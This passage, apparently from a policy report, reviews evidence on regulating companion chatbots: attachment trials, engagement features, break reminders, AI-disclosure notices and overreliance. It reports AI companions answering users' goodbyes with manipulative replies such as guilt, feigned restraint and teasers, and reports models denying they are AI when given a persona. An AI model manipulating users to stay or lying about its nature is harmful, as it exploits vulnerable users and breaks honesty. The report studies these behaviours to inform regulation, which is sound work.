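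At equal amounts of use, the voice groups also did slightly better than the text group. On a five-point scale of emotional dependence, they scored 0.07 points lower with the neutral voice and 0.11 lower with the engaging one. On a four-point scale of loneliness, they scored 0.03 to 0.04 points lower. Fang and colleagues conclude that a more human-like design does not necessarily lead to worse outcomes.

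People talked to the engaging voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text, and those who used the chatbot longer were lonelier and more dependent at the end of the experiment. If the voice kept people talking, comparing people with equal use leaves out part of its effect. But lonely people may also just talk for longer. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, and only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed it.

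In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or, as a control, playing word games. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they reported on their relationships. Among those who answered a follow-up survey four weeks later, 62% of the word-game group had kept playing after the study, while 22% of the Replika group had kept chatting.

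The researchers see a possible cause for concern because people who wanted more social contact at the start tended to see Replika as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their relationships. But the reported effects were mostly good, and a separate scale of social health showed no such link. The researchers did not vary how human Replika seemed, so a third factor, such as enthusiasm for AI, could explain the whole pattern.

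All these trials measure averages among people who mostly did not seek out a companion. Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 of ChatGPT's heaviest voice users and found that most rarely or never showed a given sign of emotional use, but a few in the top tenth showed it in more than half of their conversations. A trial of a thousand ordinary adults could easily miss serious harm to people like these.

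Interviews and chat logs do include such people, but they cannot separate cause from effect. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad about venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". The chatbot may have deepened that isolation or been the only thing relieving it.

JCOTS's caveat about the lack of causal evidence on emotional harm therefore still holds, although a large experiment now shows that a human-like manner causes attachment. The trials also enrolled only adults, whereas most of the new laws protect children. Legislators who act before anyone runs such a trial on 13-year-olds are acting out of caution, which may be reasonable.

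### What people might lose

Companion chatbots can relieve loneliness, at least briefly. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites experiments in which talking to one eased momentary loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching YouTube videos. Feeling heard was the main reason, according to *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026). The month-long trials suggest the relief does not build up. In the British experiment, the friendlier versions lifted people's mood by 2.5 points more than the colder ones, but this advantage faded.

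A chatbot may be able to make people feel heard without claiming any feelings. Kadambi and colleagues tested two kinds of empathy on a further 57 people: recognising what the user feels ("I can see why that hurt") and claiming to share the feeling ("that makes me sad too"). Recognition raised trust by about half a point out of seven and usefulness by nearly a point. Claiming to share the feeling made the chatbot seem more human but did not improve trust or usefulness. A rule could therefore ban such claims with very little loss. New York's list also forbids unprompted remarks about a minor's emotions, which could remove much of the useful recognition.

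Colder instructions can have side effects too. OpenAI and MIT told the neutral voice to be more professional. Their software classified 12.6% of its messages as failing to offer support where they should have, compared with 8.3% for the engaging voice. The neutral voice also overlooked users' distress slightly more often. A company that makes its chatbot impersonal should check that it still responds properly when someone is in trouble.

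Restricting human-like design could also make mental-health tools less effective. These tools help only if people keep using them and describe their problems honestly. Human-like design made people write more in one experiment and feel more comfortable about disclosure in another. Neither experiment tested a tool built for therapy, so the size of the loss is a guess. Exempting tools supported by clinical evidence would limit the risk.

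An impersonal default seems to have little downside for ordinary tasks. British participants found the colder versions just as helpful as the friendlier ones, and they came to find them more engaging over the month. Companies that test a chatbot's personality in single conversations will therefore tend to overestimate how much their customers would miss it.

### When a companion changes overnight

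Removing human-like features raises a separate concern when people already depend on them. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) describes how companions that had flirted with users began to answer "let's change the subject" after Replika banned erotic roleplay in 2023. Roughly half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the share of posts about mental health on Replika's Reddit forum rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. The share remained small, and people who post on the forum are probably more attached to their companions than most users.

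General-purpose chatbots can cause the same reaction. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model many users found warm, with GPT-5. In a Reddit post that received 10,000 upvotes, one user wrote that the old model had helped them "through anxiety, depression, and some of the darkest periods of my life". Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to bring GPT-4o back.

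Some of this anger was about having no choice. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes a small analysis of users' posts after GPT-4o's removal. Posts that described the switch as forced were more likely to demand rights and fair treatment, but no more likely to express grief. If that holds more widely, offering users a choice would reduce the protest but do little for those who are grieving.

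Users cannot easily move a companion to another service. When the companion app Soulmate closed, most users in one study described the event as a death, and many tried to recreate their companion elsewhere. A user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, said a copy "would not feel like the same companion". The company that runs a companion controls its model and memory, so it can alter or end the relationship at any time.

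Attachment is therefore a risk even if it does no harm until the product changes. This strengthens the case for preventing it in new users, but also means a badly timed rule could cause the distress it aims to prevent. New York's law will change how AI companions talk to teenagers who have confided in them for months. A legislature could apply such a rule to new accounts immediately, phase it in for existing users, and require companies to give anyone losing a companion the name of a person to contact.

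## Features that prolong conversations, and rules on breaks and exits

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, and they tend to earn more when people talk for longer. Companies therefore have a reason to add features that start conversations, prolong them or make them awkward to end. Legislators have mostly responded by requiring reminders to take a break, but the best experimental evidence is about how chatbots reply to users who have already decided to leave.

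### Rewards, unprompted messages and follow-up questions

In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) audited five popular companion apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. One researcher followed the same script in each, from creating an account to cancelling a subscription, and returned after gaps of four and 25 hours to see what had arrived in the meantime.

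Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users virtual currency for opening the app each day. Linky put this reward on its subscription page, so anyone collecting it also saw the offers. All three apps assigned a level to the user's "relationship" with a character. Certain actions raised the level, which unlocked features such as greater "intimacy". Linky and Paradot also gave users virtual currency for turning on notifications. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and users had to change at least four settings on two screens to turn them off.

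A ban on any of these features would be a level 1 or 2 rule. The audit recorded only what a new user saw in November 2025 and did not measure how much longer any feature kept people talking.

Follow-up questions are harder to regulate because many are useful. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of chatbot behaviour, counts a reply as an engagement hook if it extends the conversation beyond what the user asked for. Examples include withholding information to create a cliffhanger and making the user feel guilty for being away. This standard would let a chatbot keep questioning a student who asked for a quiz, but flag one that gives a recipe and then hints at a secret ingredient. It is rather strict, since it counts even "Feel free to reach out anytime" as a hook.

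Evidence on which replies prolong conversations is mostly correlational. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the logs of people who had often talked to chatbots at great length. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long as after other messages. Romantic messages may prolong conversations, or people may be more likely to turn romantic when they already intend to talk for a long time.

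### What companions say when users leave

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched real conversations for 60 expressions such as "goodbye" and "gtg". Users said goodbye in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of those with Flourish, a wellbeing app, and with a companion built for an earlier study. They were more likely to say goodbye the longer they had talked, and did so in more than half of very long conversations.

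The researchers then tested six popular apps. GPT-4o, a language model, played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion. The next message was a goodbye picked at random from a list, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers repeated this 200 times per app, and two of them classified the replies to the goodbyes. No human user was trying to leave, although the abstract describes the goodbyes as "real farewells".

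Replies were manipulative 59% of the time on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4%. Including Flourish, which produced no manipulative replies, would lower the average to 31%. The researchers chose popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI. Some of those characters may have been designed to be possessive, and some users may like them that way. But the replies came after only four exchanges, before any user could have asked for a clingy companion.

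De Freitas and colleagues tested whether these replies work by having 1,161 American adults talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants could leave at once by pressing a prominent button, or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange with an imaginary app and rated how inclined they would be to stop using it.

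| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Seconds people stayed | Messages they sent | Wish to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of something to come | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint | "Grabs you by the arm" | 13% | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
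| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

The shares total more than 100% because one reply can combine several tactics. The apps also used a sixth tactic, carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye, but it was rare and the researchers left it out of the experiments. The neutral reply in the rating experiment was a blunter "Okay. That's all for now."

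All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, is for the number of messages sent, from a baseline of almost none. The most effective reply added 82 seconds. That is not much time for one person on one evening, but a companion app can use such replies every evening.

### Curiosity, anger and the cost to the company

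Participants also rated how they had felt when the reply arrived. Curiosity helped explain why hinting at something to come kept them in the conversation. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words under all five tactics, but not the extra time, probably because annoyed people sent a quick retort and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects.

Another experiment, with 1,160 people, supports the finding on curiosity. The hint raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 without raising enjoyment. It worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one, so the effect did not depend on a bond between the user and the companion. Guilt might matter more to someone who has talked to the same companion for a year, but none of these experiments tested that.

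The researchers read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply and found that 75% of the participants repeated that they were leaving. About 43% replied politely, including some whom the chatbot had pretended to restrain and one who offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST".

The cruder tactics, restraint and emotional neglect, are risky for the company. They raised people's wish to quit by 24 to 28 points and made them more willing to warn others and to say the company deserved to be sued. The hint had none of these effects, even though people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. People were rating an imaginary app, and real customers may behave differently. If they react the same way, competition will discourage companies from using restraint and emotional neglect but not the hint, which keeps people in the conversation longest.

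### Break reminders

California requires a break reminder for minors every three hours, and the Florida House of Representatives' *HB 659* (2026) proposed the same interval. A bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) calls such a reminder a "nudge-out notification". None of these measures seems to be based on a controlled test of reminders in chatbots. In March 2026, when Virginia was considering a bill to require repeated notices, the child-safety group FOSI asked how legislators had decided the frequency (Virginia House of Delegates, *Public Comments for 03/02/2026 Communications, Technology and Innovation*, 2026).

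Reminders every three hours would miss many heavy users. A teenager who opens an app 20 times a day for eight minutes uses it for two hours and 40 minutes in total, but would never see a reminder. Frequent use may also be a better warning sign of dependence than long sessions. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who felt dependent typically used them several times a day, while the others typically used them several times a week. Those who felt dependent also more often said that their use had grown a lot. Session length did not clearly separate the two groups.

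The survey cannot show that frequent use causes dependence, and only five of the dependent participants used chatbots for companionship. The researchers also counted only large differences, so session length may matter somewhat. But the results give legislators a reason to tie reminders to how often someone returns, or how quickly their use is growing, rather than to the length of a single session.

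A reminder is also poorly suited to people who already want to leave. Most of the participants who lingered in the farewell experiment would have learned nothing new from it. A user who reads the reminder and says "I'd better take a break" also gives the companion another goodbye to answer, so a law that requires reminders should also restrict how the companion may respond to a goodbye.

Longer breaks from AI assistants seem to reduce loneliness a little. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group saw more people in person. Among the 442 who answered a survey two weeks later, the difference in loneliness was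 0.16 standard deviations. Some participants said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to a chatbot. The break made no clear difference to participants' emotional state or general wellbeing.

The researchers enforced the break by blocking more than 30 AI assistants, and they recruited people who were willing to stop using them for $40 a week. A pop-up that users can dismiss with one click is much weaker.

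### Compulsory time limits

China has tested a far stronger rule on video games. From November 2019, games companies had to limit players under 18 to 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, analysed seven billion hours of play in the 11 weeks before and after the change. They defined heavy play as more than four hours a day, six days a week. The share of accounts playing heavily in a given week rose from 0.77% to 0.88%. Similar or larger rises occurred in many other countries, so the rule probably did not cause the increase.

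Zendle and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the policy was ineffective. Children may have borrowed adults' accounts, and small developers may have ignored the rule. However, the data did not include players' ages. The games company Tencent reported in 2020 that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time on its games in China. If minors made up the same share of heavy players in this data and all of them had stopped, the rate would have fallen only from 0.77% to 0.72%. Ordinary changes in how much adults played could easily hide a drop that small. The data also came only from games that used one company's software, mostly on phones.

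In 2021 China cut minors' playing time to one hour on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. *Restricting Video Games in China* (Wang, 2026), a later study that looked at minors directly, used a nationally representative survey and found that their gaming fell sharply, although some still got round the rule. An earlier draft put the fall in total internet use at 56 minutes a day. But grades did not detectably improve, children did not clearly study more, and there were signs that their mental wellbeing got slightly worse.

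A strict limit can therefore reduce the time children spend on a product without making them better off. Its effect also depends on what they do instead. Wang's *Restricting Minors' Online Gaming* found from app data that the 2021 rule increased the use of social media and e-books. A teenager who reaches the daily limit on one companion app could move to another, or to a general-purpose chatbot.

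### Usage summaries

A usage summary tells people how often and how long they have talked to a chatbot. *Frictionless Love* (2026), a study of the roles that AI companions play, suggests prompting users to reflect on their use, but did not test such prompts. The survey by Milton and colleagues suggests that a summary should show how often people use the chatbot and whether that frequency is growing. "You opened this app 140 times this month, up from 60" would show both, whereas a weekly total of hours would show neither.

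The summary would need careful design, because a company could easily turn it into a reward. A bill in the Kentucky General Assembly (2026) lists badges for hours spent on a platform among social media features of concern. A message such as "You've talked to Luna 30 days in a row!" gives the same information as a neutral chart but encourages the user to continue the streak. A summary also relies on users to act on what they learn, and those who already feel dependent may find it accurate but not change their behavior.

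### An exit without obstacles

An exit rule would let people end a conversation without pressure, much as rules against cancellation traps let them end a subscription. It has better experimental support than any other remedy discussed here. In the experiment, people left soonest when they received a neutral farewell, which is essentially what the rule would require. Flourish already uses neutral farewells, so compliance is possible.

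The rule has to cover the AI's replies as well as the interface, because manipulative replies kept participants in the experiment talking even though they had a prominent button for ending the conversation. A regulator would have to examine only the replies to a goodbye. It could repeat the researchers' test by sending each app 200 goodbyes and counting how many replies contain a question, a new topic or an objection to the user leaving. The two people who classified the original replies agreed almost completely, so this would be much easier to score than sycophancy.

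Legislators should also avoid banning only guilt-inducing language. New York's ban on emotional appeals to minors would probably cover "I need you", but "one more thing" contains no obvious emotional appeal. A rule requiring the companion simply to acknowledge the goodbye would cover both.

Such a rule would need exceptions. "Goodbye" from someone who has been talking about suicide may mean that they intend to kill themselves, and the chatbot should respond to that danger. It should also be able to mention something the user asked for, such as a reminder to take medicine before bed. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* recommends more broadly that companions let conversations end naturally instead of creating new reasons to stay.

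The rule's main limitation is that most people leave without saying goodbye, so it would not protect them. A company could also make up for the lost conversation time by sending a notification an hour later. Rauh and colleagues told each companion that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's companion replied "Wait, please don't go!" HiWaifu's character eventually walked away, but the app shows users similar characters whenever they close a chat. An exit rule would work better if such prompts and notifications were also off by default.

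### Reducing engagement over time

*Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) proposes that states require "time-based downshifts" to make conversations less intense. Oduro is a policy manager at Data & Society, a research institute that has interviewed chatbot users and clinicians. The users generally knew they were talking to a machine and still found comfort in it, so Oduro wants design limits for adults as well as children. The proposal does not specify when a downshift should begin or what should change, and Oduro cites no test of the idea.

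The available evidence suggests that slowing down a chatbot's replies would do little to reduce use. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) used delays caused by busy servers to study the effect of waiting in about 324,000 conversations on a site where people compare chatbots. When the first answer took nearly three times as long, the share of visitors who asked a second question fell by only about two percentage points. The delay had no clear effect on whether they came back within a week. Delays would also inconvenience people with urgent questions as much as people who cannot stop talking.

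A chatbot could instead become less companion-like as the conversation goes on. This might reduce attachment, as colder versions did in the month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues, but each participant there used the same version throughout, so the experiment didn't test a change partway through. A companion that turns cold after an hour might feel like a rejection, especially to someone who has just confided in it. A safer change would remove teasers, rewards and unnecessary questions but keep the chatbot's warmth. Companies could test this fairly easily by applying it to a random group of users.

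### Why minutes are a poor measure of harm

The same amount of time with a chatbot can be helpful or harmful, even though several studies link heavy use to worse outcomes. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people had one structured conversation with a chatbot, usually for about 20 minutes, and their distress fell and stayed lower than that of people who had no such conversation. In a usage log, that conversation would look the same as 20 minutes spent trying to get away from a possessive companion chatbot, so a limit based only on time would treat them alike.

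In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the time people spent with AI each day also did not predict who benefited more from the break, but people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer gained more. The researchers suggest that AI had become a bigger part of these people's routines, including the habit of asking a chatbot instead of a person. Most participants used AI mainly for productivity, so this downside can arise without a companion chatbot or long emotional conversations.

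A better measure would be the amount of use people did not want. The clearest example is the time they spend in a conversation after saying goodbye. Suppose an app has 1,000 conversations of 15 minutes each. Users say goodbye in 200 of them, and the companion answers 74 of those goodbyes, or 37%, with a manipulative reply. Users stay an extra 45 seconds after each manipulative reply, about the average in the experiment.

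| | Without manipulative replies | With manipulative replies | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total conversation time before goodbyes | 15,000 minutes | 15,000 minutes | None |
| Time after goodbyes | 53 minutes | 109 minutes | 104% |
| Total time | 15,053 minutes | 15,109 minutes | 0.4% |

A regulator who tracked total conversation time would see almost no change, while the time users spend chatting after saying goodbye would double. Tracking time after goodbyes would also avoid flagging the breakup chatbot, since its users stay because they want to finish.

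It would not detect a problem in people who never try to leave, or who leave silently. To find these cases, a regulator could ask companies what share of conversations began with a notification, and survey a random sample of users on whether they had talked for longer than they intended. The regulator could use the same survey to check for the warning sign that Kirk and colleagues used, growing attachment with falling enjoyment. Companies could also switch a feature off for a random group of users and report the difference, which would show whether the feature gives people something they want or only makes it harder to stop.

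## Notices that the user is talking to a machine

The most common design rule for chatbots is that they must notify users that they are talking to an AI system. All twelve state laws on companion chatbots require some notice of this kind, and the European Union requires one for almost every chatbot. New York's 2025 law requires a companion app to tell users at least every three hours that it is not a person and "is unable to feel human emotion", as Higley reports in *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (2026).

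Legislators hope that these notices will stop people from trusting a chatbot too much or becoming attached to it. The notices can work if the user trusts the chatbot or is attached to it because they think it is a person. For example, someone who sends money to an online partner would probably stop if they learned that the partner was a program. But someone who has paid for Replika for a year already knows that it is a program, so a notice would give them no new information.

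### Forms of notice

Companies can give the notice in four main ways, which fall at different points on the four-level scale.

| Form | Example | Level | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | An opening message that the chatbot is an AI system | 1 | People may lose sight of it over months of use |
| Always on screen | A line reading "This is A.I." above the chat | 1 | People stop noticing it |
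| At intervals | New York's three-hourly reminder | 2 | It interrupts people who already know |
| On request | An honest answer to "Are you a human?" | 3 or 4 | It does not help people who never ask |

Only notice on request requires an inspector to read replies, because the inspector has to ask the chatbot many times what it is.

*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) argues that every chatbot should at least tell users it is an AI when they ask. Many people enjoy role-play and do not want a reminder in the middle of a scene, and anyone who becomes unsure can ask. The duty would cover only questions about whether the chatbot is a human or an AI. A companion chatbot could still answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", because that is a role it can play.

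### Article 50 of the AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied to chatbots since 2 August 2026. A company that provides an AI system meant to interact directly with people must design it so that they learn, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. The EU postponed the act's rules on high-risk systems but not this duty, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

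The act does not prescribe a form for the notice. The European Commission (2026) considers a single prominent notice before the first interaction enough in most cases, according to its guidelines. A sentence in the terms and conditions or calling the chatbot an "assistant" is not enough. The Commission also expects periodic reminders in riskier situations, such as conversations with children or people in distress, and in companion apps, where users may become attached. The chatbot must also identify itself whenever someone asks what it is or seems confused about it.

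A company can leave out the notice if the user is obviously dealing with AI, but the Commission reads this exception narrowly. A coding assistant that only professional developers can use would qualify, but a chatbot open to the public usually would not, because children and other vulnerable people may use it. In its guidelines, the Commission reasons that people who know chatbots exist may still fail to recognise one in conversation.

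According to the guidelines, the notice should help people make informed decisions about what an AI system produces, adjust their trust and avoid overreliance. The experiments on AI labels give little reason to expect that it will.

### What labels change

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all four messages. Some participants saw a label saying that an expert AI model wrote the message, some saw one saying that a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no label.

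The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label made a difference of 0.1 points compared with no label, and the margin of error allows for a reduction of at most 1.7 points. The label also had no clear effect on how accurate people found the message or whether they meant to share it.

The AI label changed what people believed about the author but made no difference to their opinions. Among those who saw the label, 95% thought an AI had written the message, compared with 31% of those who saw no label. The messages relied on evidence and expert endorsement, which may persuade people regardless of who wrote them.

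Some earlier experiments found that labels mattered more. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people found arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. That comparison is a poor guide to the effect of a law, because without the law most readers would see no label, rather than one saying a human wrote the argument. In another experiment, people who learned that an AI had written some advice rated the source as less competent but were just as willing to use the advice.

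A prominent AI label did not make a chatbot less persuasive in an experiment with live conversations. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports that 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 took effect. The chatbot had instructions to persuade them with facts and to hide that aim. People who saw no notice moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position, and those who saw the label before and during the chat moved 13.1 points. The label also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found it.

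In every group, including the one without a notice, 98% or 99% of people knew that they had talked to an AI chatbot, so the notices had almost no mistakes to correct. Even a mistake might not have mattered, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite Boissin and colleagues (2025), who found that a dialogue was about as persuasive whether people thought they were talking to an AI or to a human.

Both experiments concerned public policy, and neither measured attachment or how much people confide in a chatbot. But most participants in the ten-country study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues called a chatbot human-like even though the researchers had told them it was a chatbot. Knowing that they are talking to a chatbot evidently does not stop people from responding to its manner.

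### Telling people what the chatbot is for

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group both the AI label and the chatbot's actual instructions. These participants could read which position it would argue for, how it would try to persuade them and that it was supposed to hide this. Their opinions shifted by 6.3 points, about half as much as the others' did. They argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and liked the chatbot less, though they were not clearly angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice.

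The researchers had presented the chatbot as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so participants already had a hint of its purpose. Explaining the purpose and the method still helped. The experiment cannot separate the effects of each detail, and the instruction to conceal the aim may have caused much of the suspicion.

Companion apps could similarly notify users of facts they may not know, for example that the company earns more when people talk for longer, or that chats lack the legal confidentiality of therapy sessions. Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University whom Higley interviewed, is concerned about the lack of confidentiality because people tell companions very personal things.

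Such a notice would be harder to write for a companion chatbot than for a campaign chatbot. The campaign's chatbot had its aim written into its instructions, but a companion that became clingy through training may have no instruction to quote. A company could also describe its chatbot's purpose misleadingly, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want these notices to be binding and open to audit. They add that the notices may have less effect as people get used to them.

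### Whether people read standing notices

In January 2026, Claude and Character.AI displayed their AI notices in small type. Gausen and colleagues suggest that the companies may have done this deliberately, to satisfy transparency rules without spoiling the experience for users who want immersion. The European Commission warns of "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring a notice that is always there.

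People read a notice if it is prominent and new. In the British experiment, 98% of those who saw only the AI label recalled it afterwards. But 30% of people who had seen no label also said they remembered one, so some of the correct answers may have been guesses.

One short conversation also cannot show how people respond to a notice after months of use. If an app shows a notice at the start of each session, a teenager who opens it 20 times a day would see the notice about 600 times a month and might stop noticing it. A larger typeface would slow this down, but the British label did not reduce persuasion even though it was large and almost everyone remembered it.

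### The dispute over repeated reminders

In a February 2026 opinion paper, Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, argued against assuming that repeating a notice in a pop-up will help when people overlook a standing one. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* explains their reasoning.

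Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots usually know what they are talking to and become attached anyway. For example, *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who found these conversations emotionally significant despite knowing that they were artificial. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* suggests a reason. Through repeated conversations, users come to expect a companion to remember certain things, speak in a certain way and respond to their recurring worries, and a notice that the companion is a machine does not change those expectations.

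Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think that reminders could strengthen attachment. People often confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so will not judge them or turn their classmates against them, and confiding makes people feel closer. This part of the argument is weaker because it requires reminders to make people confide more, and users who already know that the companion is a machine learn nothing new from a reminder.

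Their warning about distress is more convincing, because a reminder can hurt people even when it tells them something they already know. The researchers point to work on a "bittersweet paradox", in which users draw comfort from a companion while feeling sad that it is not human. They also fear that, in extreme cases, a reminder could lead someone to think of suicide as a way of joining the companion in its own reality. One young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message. That is a reason for caution, although the university's account mentions no case in which a reminder prompted the wish.

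The best case for reminders is in the Commission's guidelines, which recommend them for long or immersive conversations and for groups such as children, the elderly and people with disabilities, who may lose track of what they are talking to. The label experiments tested adults who take online surveys, who may be much better informed than these groups. Gallegos and colleagues also found that older participants reacted more negatively to an AI author than to a human one, so a notice may affect some groups more than the average suggests. In discussing reminders, the guidelines mention the risks of habituation and disruption but not distress.

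New York's wording also improves on a plain AI label by telling users that the companion cannot feel human emotion. Someone can know that a companion is a program and still believe that it misses them when they are away. The statement about emotion at least addresses that belief, which neither label experiment measured, but it is probably also the statement most likely to upset a lonely user.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo do not oppose all reminders, but they want research into the wording and timing, including when a company should pause reminders to protect someone's mental health. A companion app company could test reminders by randomly assigning new adult users to different versions or to none, then comparing their loneliness, attachment and willingness to confide after a few months. The company would need to track distress from the first day and stop the trial if a reminder was doing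 harm.

A reminder on a fixed three-hour timer would appear whether the user was planning a holiday or talking about suicide. A law could reduce the risk of interrupting someone in a crisis by letting companies postpone the reminder and show a helpline number instead.

### Bots that pose as people

A notice is more useful to people who mistake the machine for a human. Gausen and colleagues expect this mistake to become more common as companies build AI into phone lines and messaging services, where people are used to reaching humans. A caller who thinks a human agent is listening may share information they would not give a machine. In a romance scam, the victim's trust depends almost entirely on believing that the other person exists.

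A scammer can leave out the badge that would tell a victim they are talking to a machine. Gausen and colleagues therefore want developers to build the model itself so that it answers honestly when asked whether it is a machine, whatever an app maker does. They tested how close six text models came to this by asking 20 versions of the question under 35 sets of instructions and repeating each combination ten times.

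Most of the six models tested almost always disclosed that they were AI when their instructions described them as a helpful assistant. Giving them a simple persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, brought the rate below 50% for most models. One reply was "No, I'm Marcus—just a regular guy." When the instructions forbade the models to say that they were AI, all six disclosed it less than 1.5% of the time. Adding a line that told them always to disclose it when asked still left the rate below 25%.

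The models included GPT-4o and others that are now old, and the researchers asked each question only once per conversation, in English. Newer models may do better. The results still show why a regulator should test a chatbot in the persona customers meet, not just the underlying model with its ordinary instructions.

Even a model that always admits to being an AI when asked would not protect people who never think to ask. Kidnapping scams already use cloned voices of family members to demand ransom, and a frightened parent is unlikely to ask whether the caller is an AI. Notices are also less effective against criminals like these than against careless companies.

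When a chatbot claims to be a licensed therapist, a user can read "This is A.I." at the top of the screen and still think that the service has a clinical licence or that a therapist supervises it. The state bans on posing as a mental health professional address this claim directly, and a notice stating that no clinician reads the chat could support them.

The badge should not become a defence for the company in such a case, and in the EU it would not be one. The European Commission's guidelines state that a system can comply with Article 50 of the AI Act and still be unlawful under other parts of the act, including the ban on manipulative techniques.

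## Interface choices that lead users to accept wrong answers

Someone who knows that a chatbot is a machine can still believe it when it is wrong. Users like the shopper who got the wrong return deadline need some sign that an answer may be false. The chatbot could hedge, the screen could show a confidence score or links to sources, or the app could make users think before they see an answer. Several of these measures make people accept fewer wrong answers. Some also lead people to reject right answers, so a rule based only on how many wrong answers people accept could leave users worse informed.

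### Measuring both kinds of mistake

The overreliance rate is the share of a chatbot's wrong answers that users accept, and the underreliance rate is the share of its right answers that they reject. If a chatbot gives 20 wrong answers and 80 right ones, a user who accepts 15 of the wrong ones and rejects 8 of the right ones has an overreliance rate of 75% and an underreliance rate of 10%.

A company could eliminate overreliance by making its chatbot so tentative that nobody believed it. At the other extreme, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people can score well by following an accurate system on everything, even if they can't tell its good advice from its bad. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information, people who trusted chatbots more gave better answers when the chatbot was right and worse ones when it was wrong.

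Underreliance can be the bigger problem for skilled users. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that quiz teams missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from correct AI advice, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. A second AI opinion was not a reliable safeguard, because teams abandoned a correct answer more than 10% of the time when the AI systems agreed on a wrong one.

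A user who agrees with a chatbot's wrong answer might have made the same mistake alone. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) therefore had 400 Americans answer each question before seeing advice from GPT-4o, and counted only the cases where the advice differed from the person's answer. They divided the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate at which they followed bad advice. A ratio of 1 means that people cannot tell good advice from bad. On logic questions from the American law school admission test, the ratio for ordinary chatbot answers was only 1.17.

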